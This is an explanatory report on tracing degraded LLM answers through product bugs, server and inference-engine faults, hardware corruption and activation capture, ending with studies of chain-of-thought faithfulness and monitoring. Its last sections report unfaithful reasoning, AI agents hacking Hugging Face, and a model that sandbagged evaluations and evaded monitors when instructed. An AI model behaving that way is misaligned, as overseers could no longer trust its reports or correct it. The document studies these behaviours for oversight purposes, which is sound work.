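A test can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a right answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, average accuracy falls by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions that the model gets 80% right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points from one run to the next. To catch the fault, the test would also have to go through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has said it will run its evaluations continuously on its production systems for this reason.

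Each fault had its own symptoms and affected different models and services at different rates, so the complaints looked like random degradation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the root causes.

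### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, Anthropic traced the next set of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, where it assembles prompts, sends them to Anthropic's API and carries out the tool calls that come back. The API and the servers behind it worked correctly throughout. They answered exactly the requests they received, so even a perfect server log would have shown no fault.

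On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change in a dialogue box, but most users kept the new default, and many found the tool less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Claude Code sends the effort setting with every request, so a developer who recorded request parameters could have seen the change on the first day.

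Anthropic made the second change to save money. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, so that the reasons for its previous edits stay in the prompt. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the server's cached copy of the prompt had expired and the server would have to recompute the whole prompt. Anthropic decided to shorten the prompt at that point by cutting the old reasoning once.

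A bug in the version released on 26 March made Claude Code repeat the cut on every later turn. If a session had ten blocks of reasoning before a lunch break, the first request after it should have kept only the latest block, and the next three requests should have had two, three and four blocks. Instead, each had one. If a user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model could even lose its reasoning about the current task. The model forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

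Each cut also caused cache misses, and Anthropic believes these are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A fall in cache hits was therefore a clue in the ordinary metrics, though it would have suggested a cost problem.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and daily use by the company's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. They later gave the faulty code changes to two of Anthropic's models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

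On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. The engineers then ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to measure each one's effect, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who asked Anthropic to at least tell people when the system prompt changes.

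### What one customer's session files showed

Claude Code saves a file for each session on the user's computer. A widely shared analysis covers 6,852 of these files, with 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April 2026. LeadDev attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The text is also available as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). According to its introduction, Claude wrote it from benvanik's data.

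The files recorded each tool call, so the analysis could measure how the model worked without judging the quality of its code:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

From 12 March the files contained no readable reasoning, but every block of reasoning still had a signature, a long string of characters. In 7,146 earlier blocks that had both, the length of the signature and the length of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.971. Although signatures were not meant as a measurement, the analysis used their length to estimate that the median block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

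Anthropic's account supports the general complaint that Claude Code got worse in March, and a lower default effort should reduce reasoning. But the account doesn't explain the timing in these files, where most of the decline came before 4 March. Files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 2.8 by the week of 16 February. The estimated length of reasoning stayed nearly the same after the default changed. The bug that deleted reasoning began on 26 March, too late to affect the figures in the table, and the prompt edit came after the data ended.

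The model and the work also changed in those weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, and benvanik went from running one to three sessions at a time to running ten or more across more projects. The analysis also reports 173 occasions after 8 March when a script caught the model stopping early or avoiding responsibility, compared with none before. That contrast is weak evidence because the user built the script in response to those incidents. The evidence that Anthropic rationed reasoning at busy hours is even weaker. The hour with the longest estimated reasoning had only 13 samples, and Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

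On the forum Hacker News, bcherny, writing for Anthropic, described another possible cause after reading five transcripts from a user whose requests all asked for high effort. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but another still got poor results. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list this cause, so it remains unconfirmed. Spotting the pattern required a count of reasoning tokens for each turn, because a session's average could look normal even if several turns had none.

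### Investigations at OpenAI

Complaints can also grow without any one large fault causing them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, after users reported that it had got worse from mid-September 2025. The team made all employees use the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn on different code for different users. It also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it.

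OpenAI found several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, so OpenAI stopped using it. Codex summarises long conversations to make room, and its accuracy fell with each summary. There was also a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's users had seen much the same symptom two months earlier because of a misconfigured TPU optimisation, so engineers would not have been able to identify the cause from the symptom alone.

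Tibo and colleagues also compared the token values that reached the model across several months of software versions. They found two extra newline characters around tool descriptions and concluded that these had no effect on performance. A difference that small might easily not have shown up in saved text. Overall, they found no single fault that would explain a steady decline.

A similar investigation in May 2026 did find faults. On 15 May, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, shared a post in which the Codex lead wrote that the team had nothing conclusive on reports of worse answers from GPT-5.5 and that "systems are healthy". Editor J (2026) reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that OpenAI then acknowledged two bugs that had degraded the model in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and announced a complete fix the next day.

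### Bugs in inference engines

Companies publish postmortems only for faults that many people noticed. Open-source projects keep public lists of bugs, which cover a wider range. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs that developers of five engines, including vLLM, had closed by December 2024. About 65% caused a crash. Of the 664 that appeared while the engine was loading models or answering requests, 121 produced unexpected output.

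In 102 cases the generated text itself was wrong. The most common sign was garbled characters (37 cases), followed by meaningless text (20), answers that differed between setups with all randomness turned off (17), text of the wrong length (15) and repetition (13). A reader can spot most of these at a glance. Few people would file a bug report against the server over a fluent but wrong answer, so the study probably undercounts faults that produce such answers.

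llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers, had a bug involving Mirostat, a sampling method that adjusts its randomness as it generates text. Several parallel workers shared the method's running value, so one request could interfere with the sampling of another. An engineer who replayed either request alone would have seen nothing wrong. Scheinert and colleagues also cite an analysis of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, which found that existing tests had missed most of the bugs it examined.

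In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked only for silent errors and found 90 in vLLM and SGLang. Of the 70 that developers had closed, 44% lowered benchmark scores while the text still looked fine, which was the most common symptom. About 31% came from the engine's general logic, roughly a quarter from the code for a particular model, and roughly another quarter from GPU kernels. The rest were purely numerical precision problems.

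In the worst example, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on one benchmark fell by nearly 30% when it ran in vLLM. Some layers of Gemma 3 should use only recent tokens and others the whole text, but vLLM restricted every layer to recent tokens. On an arithmetic problem about a sandwich order, both vLLM and a correct implementation priced the items at $15, $3 and $2. The correct implementation reached a total of $29, while vLLM's version added 15, 15 and 15 and gave $100. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause.

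Developers often diagnose such bugs by running the same model in a slower, trusted implementation and comparing the numbers inside. Ekka, the researchers' tool, automates this. It uses a language model to match up the parts of the two programs, then calculates an error ratio for each part:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T is the output of a part in the suspect engine, X_R is the trusted version's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the trusted version's output at full precision. The bars measure the size of the difference, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If rounding alone moves the trusted output by 0.020 and the suspect engine is off by 0.022, R is 1.1 and rounding explains the difference. If the engine is off by 0.5, R is 25. The error carries into later parts, so Ekka searches for the earliest one where R rises above 1.5 and stays high. In the researchers'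 tests, 99% of correct parts scored below 1.41 and every faulty one scored above 3.

On 17 known bugs, Ekka's first attempt included the faulty part among its three candidates 80% of the time, at about $30 per bug. It also diagnosed four open bugs, and developers confirmed all four. The method needs a correct implementation for comparison and a fault that appears reliably while someone records the model's internal numbers. Anthropic's top-k bug would have been difficult to diagnose this way because its behavior could change when debugging tools were on.

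### Hardware that computes the wrong number

Correct software can still give a wrong answer on a faulty chip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) sorts the effects of hardware faults into four categories from the Open Compute Project, an industry group. A fault may have no effect on the output, or the chip may detect and repair the error, as error-correcting memory does with a flipped bit. The chip may also detect an error it can't repair. In the fourth case, called *silent data corruption*, the chip produces a wrong result and gives no warning. Much of a chip's memory has error correction, but some of its arithmetic circuits have no such protection.

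The effect depends on which bit changes. In bf16, flipping the last bit of 1.0 makes it 1.0078, which is no worse than ordinary rounding. Flipping the sign bit makes it −1, and flipping the highest bit of the exponent makes it infinity. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how infinities and invalid numbers can spread through the model's layers. vLLM's counter of requests with invalid logits might catch those, but it would miss a sign change that left all later numbers valid.

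Some faults are intermittent. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) attributes silent corruption partly to ageing components and manufacturing defects, and simulates errors that recur only at certain temperatures, workloads or power levels. A chip with such a defect could pass a test when idle but make mistakes under load.

These studies introduce faults deliberately, so they are better evidence of what a fault can do than of how many wrong answers hardware causes in service. Their results also depend on how corruption is defined. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) counts any changed token as silent corruption, so replacing "big" with "large" counts the same as replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney".

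### Telling product, server and hardware faults apart

In the best-documented cases, the fault was either in the product (the program that builds the request) or on the server side, which includes routing. The requests would normally have had a success status in every case, so the table lists only what else ordinary records could have contained. The times run from the start of each fault to the first fix, except that ChatGPT's starts at OpenAI's first notice.

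| Fault | Where | Further clue in ordinary records | What exposed it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's garbled text | Server | None likely | Users' screenshots | Under 17 hours |
| Claude's routing error | Server | The server's name, if traced | User reports and an investigation | 30 days |
| Claude's stray characters | Server | None likely | Visible errors in answers | 8 days |
| Claude's missing likeliest token | Server | None likely | A short program that failed only on TPUs | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 |
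| Claude Code's lower effort | Product | The effort setting | User feedback | 34 days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Product | More cache misses | Users' reproducible examples | 15 days |
| Claude Code's prompt edit | Product | Shorter replies | Tests with lines of the prompt removed | 4 days |
| Gemma 3 in vLLM | Server | None likely | Tracing the model's code | Months |

A product fault changes the request. If an engineer has saved complete requests from before and after the complaints began, she can compare them and find a lower effort setting, missing reasoning or a new sentence in the prompt. She can also send the older request straight to the API, and if the answers are good again, the server is probably working correctly.

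A server fault changes the computation without changing the request. DiFR checks recorded tokens against a trusted copy of the model, which can expose a sampler that keeps dropping the most likely token. Finding a routing error requires a record of which server handled each request, because the bad answers come from one group of machines. OpenAI's engineers had that record for Codex once they linked users' feedback to the hardware.

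A defective chip can look like a routing error because the bad answers also come from one place, but with a defective chip that place is a single machine, and its neighbours run the same software without trouble. Cankaya found that two GPUs of the same model gave identical results, which suggests that an engineer can test a suspect GPU by running the same request on it and on another of the same model, with the same software and batch sizes, and comparing the results. If the defect is intermittent, she may have to repeat the test under heavy load. If radiation flipped a single bit while the model was answering "Sydney", the chip will have worked normally since, and every replay will give the correct answer, "Canberra".

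## Recording a model's internal state while it serves users

If the server had saved the numbers inside the model when it answered "Sydney", an engineer could look for the flipped bit directly. The main obstacle is the storage required. In a model with 80 layers that represents each token by a vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers, saving one vector per layer takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 1.31 megabytes, per token. A 1,000-token answer would need 1.3 gigabytes, compared with four kilobytes for its token IDs, and a million such answers a day would need 1.3 petabytes.

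One vector per layer also leaves out most of what the model computes. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a post by the developers of the capture tool DMI-Lib, compares that tool with vLLM's own on Qwen3-4B, a small model. vLLM's tool saves 37 tables of hidden states for each request. DMI-Lib makes about 438 copies of internal values on each pass through the model and records about 13 times as much data per token. Neither tool saves the full table of attention weights, which fast attention routines never write out. For a 1,000-token text in a model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, that table would have 5.1 billion entries and take about 10 gigabytes.

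Researchers run into these problems with far less traffic. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) describes several weeks to months of experiments on open models, which produced about three terabytes of data, mostly hidden states. Saving the states slowed generation substantially and was the main demand on computing resources. At 1.31 megabytes per token, three terabytes would hold only about 2,300 answers of 1,000 tokens.

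### Why fast servers are hard to instrument

GPUs do arithmetic much faster than they move numbers to and from memory. Engineers therefore *fuse* several operations into one kernel, which keeps intermediate values on the chip instead of writing them to memory. A capture tool can't copy those values without changing the kernel.

Fusion can also make a tool copy the wrong numbers. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an example in vLLM. Each layer should add its result to the residual stream and return the sum. In models of the Llama family, vLLM postpones the last addition to fuse it with the first step of the next layer. The layer therefore returns two tables, the output of its MLP block and the residual stream without that output. A tool that takes only the first table gets the wrong numbers and no error message. Khatri's open-source tool, also called Undercurrent, adds the two tables.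 If a layer returns a single table, as in GPT-2, the tool uses it unchanged. If a layer returns anything else, the tool stops with an error. A test before each release runs small models in both vLLM and Transformers and requires the captured values to agree to within 0.1%.

CUDA graphs cause a different problem. The server records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it without running the Python code that produced it, so the replay skips any Python function a developer has attached to a layer. Undercurrent therefore needs vLLM to run without CUDA graphs, which slows the model even before the tool copies anything. Yu and colleagues measured this kind of slowdown on Qwen3-1.7B with their tool, DMI-Lib. A version that called Python at each capture point slowed decoding by 64%, and about 95% of that slowdown came from the computation rather than the copying. The normal version,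 which keeps the graphs, slowed decoding by 5%.

The numbers also have to leave the GPU. An H100 can read its own memory at about 3,350 gigabytes a second, but the link to the rest of the computer carries at most about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. Saving one vector per layer produces 1.31 megabytes per token, so about 49,000 tokens a second would fill the link. Prefill comes much closer to that rate than decoding does, because it processes many prompt tokens in one pass.

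A tool must also identify whose numbers it is copying, or an engineer could study the wrong user's conversation. Suppose a step includes the greeting's fourteen prompt tokens and one token each from two other conversations. Each layer then produces a table of sixteen rows, with nothing in it to show which rows belong to which user. In the next step the greeting needs only one row, and new requests may have joined. Undercurrent therefore matches rows to requests again at every step, using the scheduler's list of requests and their token counts.

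### How DMI-Lib copies numbers out

DMI-Lib, which Yu and colleagues described in May 2026, separates the copying from the model's computation. A developer marks each *capture point* with two lines in the model's code. When the GPU reaches that point, a small kernel copies the values to a reserved area of GPU memory, and the model continues running. Because the copy is an ordinary GPU operation, vLLM can include it in a CUDA graph.

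The reserved area is a *ring buffer*, a fixed block of memory that DMI-Lib fills from start to end and then reuses from the start. After each copy, the kernel writes a short entry giving the position and length of the new data to memory that the main processor can check with little overhead. A program on the main processor checks for these entries and, once enough have accumulated, moves the data out of the GPU in one large batch while the model continues to run.

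The copied data initially has no labels, but the server knows before each step which requests will run and in what order the GPU will reach the capture points. DMI-Lib uses this to prepare a list of request IDs, token positions and table shapes in the same order. After the data leaves the GPU, DMI-Lib matches each piece with the next item on the list, splits the tables by request and token, and stores the resulting pieces in a database. If a model runs on several GPUs, each GPU exports its own part, and an analyst can use the labels to put the parts together later.

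These labels could also connect the internal numbers to the server's ordinary records. Sisodia (2026) reviewed five research projects on monitoring in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* and found no existing system that correlates a model's internal confidence with infrastructure faults. If both sets of records carried a request ID, an engineer could at least look up the trace for the same request.

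The ring buffer can absorb a brief surplus of data but not a lasting one. If the capture points produce 80 gigabytes a second and the link exports 50, a two-gigabyte buffer fills in 67 milliseconds and a four-gigabyte one in 133. The operator can reduce the load in advance by switching off some capture points. If the buffer still fills up, DMI-Lib by default makes the model wait until there is room, so no data is lost. Alternatively, the model can keep running while DMI-Lib stops recording some requests. It can stop recording the newest requests first, because the older ones will probably finish sooner and leave complete records. It can also give priority to requests with particular IDs or prompt prefixes.

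### What capture costs

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, using an H100 and prompts from two collections of real chats. With seven capture points per layer, the library added between 0.4% and 6.8% to the time for processing a fixed set of requests. In a simulation of live traffic under moderate load, the average overhead was about 6%. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, took 7.3 milliseconds per token instead of 7.0. The ring buffer also takes a little memory, which reduced the largest batch that fitted on the GPU with Qwen3-14B from 124 requests to 116.

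Overhead was much higher when the link couldn't keep up. In a separate prefill-only test, a small set of capture points added 13% to 32%. Using all 325 capture points, which included the full attention tables and so required a slower attention routine, added 575% to 726%, making the same work take about seven to eight times as long. In a similar overload, dropping some requests from the record cut the overhead from 692% to 56%, which would still be too high for most live services.

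The older tools in the comparison interrupt the model more. PyTorch, the library developers use to write most of these models, lets them attach functions called *hooks* to parts of a model. NNsight is a research library for inspecting models. TensorRT-LLM, an inference engine from NVIDIA, has a debug interface that returns internal values. vLLM Hook is an IBM add-on for vLLM.

| Tool | How it captures | Reported cost |
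|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | Copies on the GPU and exports in the background | 0.4–6.8% on a fixed set of requests |
| PyTorch hooks | Call a Python function at each capture point | 34–60% on the same test |
| NNsight | Traces the model from Python | 54–71% on the same test |
| TensorRT-LLM debug interface | Copies each step's values out before continuing | 9.3 ms per token for Qwen3-4B, compared with 4.5 for vLLM without capture |
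| vLLM Hook, version 0 | Makes the model wait for each copy | 152–252 ms to the first token, compared with 12–34 without capture |
| vLLM Hook, version 1 | Includes the capture in the CUDA graph | "Small", with no figure |
| Undercurrent | Runs a probe on the values and keeps the result | No measurable slowdown for GPT-2 on a laptop, not measured on a GPU |

DMI-Lib's developers ran the first five of these tests themselves, and some of their choices favour their tool. They kept its database in memory during the main tests. In a separate test, writing the database to disk made the whole run take about 5% longer than using no database. The TensorRT-LLM figure also compares two different engines, so capture may account for only part of the gap.

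The figure for vLLM Hook is out of date. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version, released in November, that keeps the CUDA graphs by default and can recover attention weights without slowing down the attention routine. The tool saves the queries and keys, the vectors from which the model computes those weights, and an analysis program multiplies them later. An operator can limit how much the tool saves. One sample configuration selects 41 attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter model and saves only the last token's queries.

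vLLM itself has been able to save hidden states since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it borrows the machinery of speculative decoding, where some methods already pass hidden states from the main model to a small drafting model. vLLM replaces the drafting model with a dummy that stores the states in its own cache, and a connector writes them to a file. For Qwen3-8B, an 8,000-token text and four layers come to 268 megabytes, which is too much to return in a web response, so the response contains the file's location instead. An operator who uses this feature probably can't use real speculative decoding on the same server.

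The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction saved states only for the prompt. *Hidden State Extraction* now lists a per-request option that adds the states of the generated tokens. The saved file also contains the exact token IDs. The operator has to stop vLLM from splitting long prompts over several steps, so one very long prompt can delay other users' tokens.

### When capture changes the output

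Recording an internal value can change the answer an engineer is trying to explain. A fused kernel may hold a number in 32 bits between two operations. For a tool to copy that number, the kernel must first write it to memory, usually in bf16, and the next operation then uses the rounded number.

Yu and colleagues checked each capture point on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM. Copying the queries and keys changed the output in bf16 but not in FP32. Copying the attention values, the inputs and outputs of the MLP blocks, or the final logits left the output bit-for-bit identical in both formats. An engineer can therefore avoid changing the output by choosing capture points carefully, although the safe points may differ for another model or compiler version, which might fuse different operations. vLLM Hook needs the queries and keys to recover attention weights, so an operator who uses it for this in bf16 should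 compare outputs with capture on and off.

Even if a capture point leaves the arithmetic alone, it makes each step slightly longer, so more requests may arrive before the next step and change the batches. When capture is always on, the recorded states still belong to the answers that users received. But if an engineer turns it on only after a complaint, the server runs a slightly different program from the one that produced the answer. Anthropic's top-k bug, which depended on whether debugging tools were on, could disappear as a result.

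### Recording fewer requests or fewer numbers

An operator who can't store everything can choose a smaller record. The sizes below are for the 80-layer model and answers of 1,000 tokens, without the prompts:

| What the server keeps | One answer | A million answers |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per layer for every token | 1.3 GB | 1.3 PB |
| The same, for one request in 1,000 | 1.3 GB, if recorded | 1.3 TB |
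| One layer for every token | 16 MB | 16 TB |
| One layer for the last token | 16 KB | 16 GB |
| One probe score per token | 4 KB | 4 GB |
| Token IDs | 4 KB | 4 GB |

Recording a random sample works well for studying typical behaviour, such as whether internal states shifted after a software update. But as with sampled traces, the sample is unlikely to include the answer that prompted a particular complaint.

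A provider could instead save the states only when something looks wrong. The trigger could be a safety filter, a probe's score or a user's complaint, but the states must still exist when it fires. At a million answers a day, holding every state for ten minutes would take about nine terabytes of temporary storage, and a user who complains the next morning would be too late. If capture starts only when a filter flags something halfway through an answer, the record lacks the earlier states that led up to the flag.

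The server can also run a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from the internal state, and keep only its score. Undercurrent does this either in the background or before the next token. Running the probe before the next token lets the server stop the answer, although on vLLM the server will usually generate at least one more token first. If the server has to wait for a probe, every other request in the batch waits too.

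A background probe can fall behind the model. On GPT-2, Khatri tested a probe that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model. When Undercurrent could drop data, the model ran at normal speed, but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 vectors. When the model had to wait for the probe, the probe processed all of them, but output fell from 21.3 to 9.9 tokens a second. If data can be dropped, a missing alarm could mean that the probe found nothing or that it never received the relevant token, so an operator should also store the number of dropped vectors.

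Some probes combine evidence from the whole conversation, which might seem to require keeping every earlier vector. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that a probe with a fixed query doesn't need them. Such a probe gives each token a value v and a weight exp(s), and its score A is the weighted average of the values. With each new token, the server can update the average from the previous one:

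Dₙ = Dₙ₋₁ + exp(sₙ)

Aₙ = (Dₙ₋₁ Aₙ₋₁ + exp(sₙ) vₙ) / Dₙ

Here D is the total weight so far. Suppose the first two tokens each have a weight of 1, and their values are 1 and 3. Their average is 2 and the total weight is 2. A third token with a weight of 2 and a value of 5 raises the average to (2 × 2 + 2 × 5) / 4 = 3.5. The server has to store only the running average and the total weight, so it can discard each vector after using it.

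Large laboratories have described this kind of capture in their products. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that probes for detecting misuse now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic whose first stage is a probe that reuses activations the model has already computed. In a shadow deployment, which doesn't affect users' answers, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. OpenAI says it serves two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. All three systems need an activation only until they have computed a score, so their use doesn't show that any of these companies keeps the activations.

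A stored score is useful only for the property the probe measures. If the operator ran a probe for requests about cyberattacks, its scores wouldn't help explain why the model chose Sydney. An engineer also can't apply next month's better probe to this month's scores.

### Recomputing the states later

If the operator stores the token IDs, an engineer can compute most of the unsaved internal state later. In a standard language model, the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so she can give a copy of the model the original prompt and the recorded answer as one prompt. A single prefill then computes the states at every position, without random sampling. With vLLM's extraction feature, she can send the recorded IDs, request one token of output and save the states for the whole prompt.

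A million answers a day produce four gigabytes of token IDs. If ten of those answers lead to complaints, an investigator can recompute one vector per layer for each of their tokens. This produces only 13 gigabytes, which she can delete afterwards. She can also return to the same answer with a different tool or choose other layers, which wouldn't be possible if the server had saved only one layer or a score.

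Researchers who train probes make a similar choice between storing activations and recomputing them. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads a single layer, because this lets researchers try many probe designs quickly. They report that Cunningham and colleagues prefer to generate activations during training, because their probes read several layers and each layer adds to the storage needed. Recomputing makes even more sense for investigating complaints, because an engineer will examine very few of the stored answers.

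To recompute the internal states, an engineer needs the exact weights, any adapter, and the complete token sequence, including any system prompt and hidden reasoning. She also needs to know whether anything altered the states as the model ran. vLLM Hook can add a vector to a layer's output to steer the model's behaviour. If the operator used such a vector and the engineer leaves it out, she will get the states of an unsteered model.

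The software used for recomputation should match the original too. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between the hidden states of Transformers and vLLM can cause a whole class of bugs. Even on the original server, the recomputed numbers will usually differ slightly because of rounding, but this probably matters little unless two tokens were almost equally likely.

The larger limitation is that a healthy copy computes what the model should have computed. If a chip flipped a bit, a kernel failed only at one batch size, or the server read a damaged cache entry, the recomputed states won't contain the error. If the server sent the request to the wrong version of the model, the recomputed states may look normal but come from a version that didn't write the answer.

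An engineer can still use the recorded tokens to detect that something went wrong. Suppose an English answer contains a Thai character, and the copy gives that character a probability of one in a billion. The original server almost certainly did something different from the copy, but the engineer can't tell whether a layer computed a wrong value or the sampler picked the wrong token. If the recorded word is "Sydney" and the copy gives it a probability of 4%, there may have been no fault.

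Saving a small record of the model's internal state as it answers would help separate these cases. For a 1,000-token answer, TOPLOC's record of the largest hidden-state values would add about eight kilobytes to the four kilobytes of token IDs. If the stored values match the recomputed ones but the chosen token is extremely unlikely, the engineer should look for a fault after the last layer, for example in the sampler. If the values don't match, she should check the weights, the prompt and the hardware. TOPLOC is designed to tolerate rounding differences, so it could miss a small error that only changed the choice between two almost equally likely tokens.

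## What reasoning text and internal states can explain

Suppose the engineer has ruled out a fault, and a trusted copy of the model also gives "Sydney" a high probability. She now wants to know why the model produced "Sydney" rather than "Canberra".

### Whether reasoning text mentions what influenced the answer

A model's reasoning text can give a plausible argument for an answer that really depended on something else. The text might read "Australia's largest city is Sydney, so the capital is Sydney" when something other than the city's size led to the answer. To find out how often this happens, researchers need cases where they already know what influenced the answer.

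In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning text mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

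Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Reasoning disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
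| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure.

The rates depend heavily on the definition used. For those in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and accepted any match. It gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint. A model that mentions the professor and then invents another justification would pass the second test but probably not the first.

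Some of the cases counted as undisclosed influence may have been ordinary variation between runs, in which case the reasoning had no influence to disclose. A sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. If ordinary variation caused all of those switches and was equally common with the other hints, it would account for 186 of the 650 cases in the table's first row.

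Young also used keywords to compare the reasoning with the final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one answer and the models gave it without explaining it. Either way, an application that saves only the answer loses most of these mentions of the hint.

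Reasoning text tends to reveal more when a problem needs several steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which monitors did better when an added condition shaped the steps before the final answer than when a cue mainly affected the answer itself. A hint that names the answer can change the model's choice without changing those steps.

Some reasoning steps may have no effect on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether 16 models needed each written step to reach their answer. For most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. A model that can answer an easy question immediately may still write out steps it doesn't need.

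An engineer can run a similar test on a stored answer. She can delete "Australia's largest city is Sydney" from the reasoning and have the model continue from there. If the probability of the answer "Sydney" falls from 80% to 4%, that sentence contributed heavily to the answer. She would still have to explain why the model wrote the sentence.

### Reasoning text as a warning sign

Incomplete reasoning text can still help a monitor catch bad behaviour, as long as the behaviour often leaves signs in it. Sisodia summarises a study by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who scored each monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of harmless cases it left alone. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Sisodia reports that monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better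 in nearly all settings than those that saw only the model's actions. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and asking the model follow-up questions also helped.

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

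This kind of monitoring has since become harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that it hid messages in innocent-looking text. Because Astra was following instructions to evade, these tests don't measure how often its reasoning is misleading in ordinary use.

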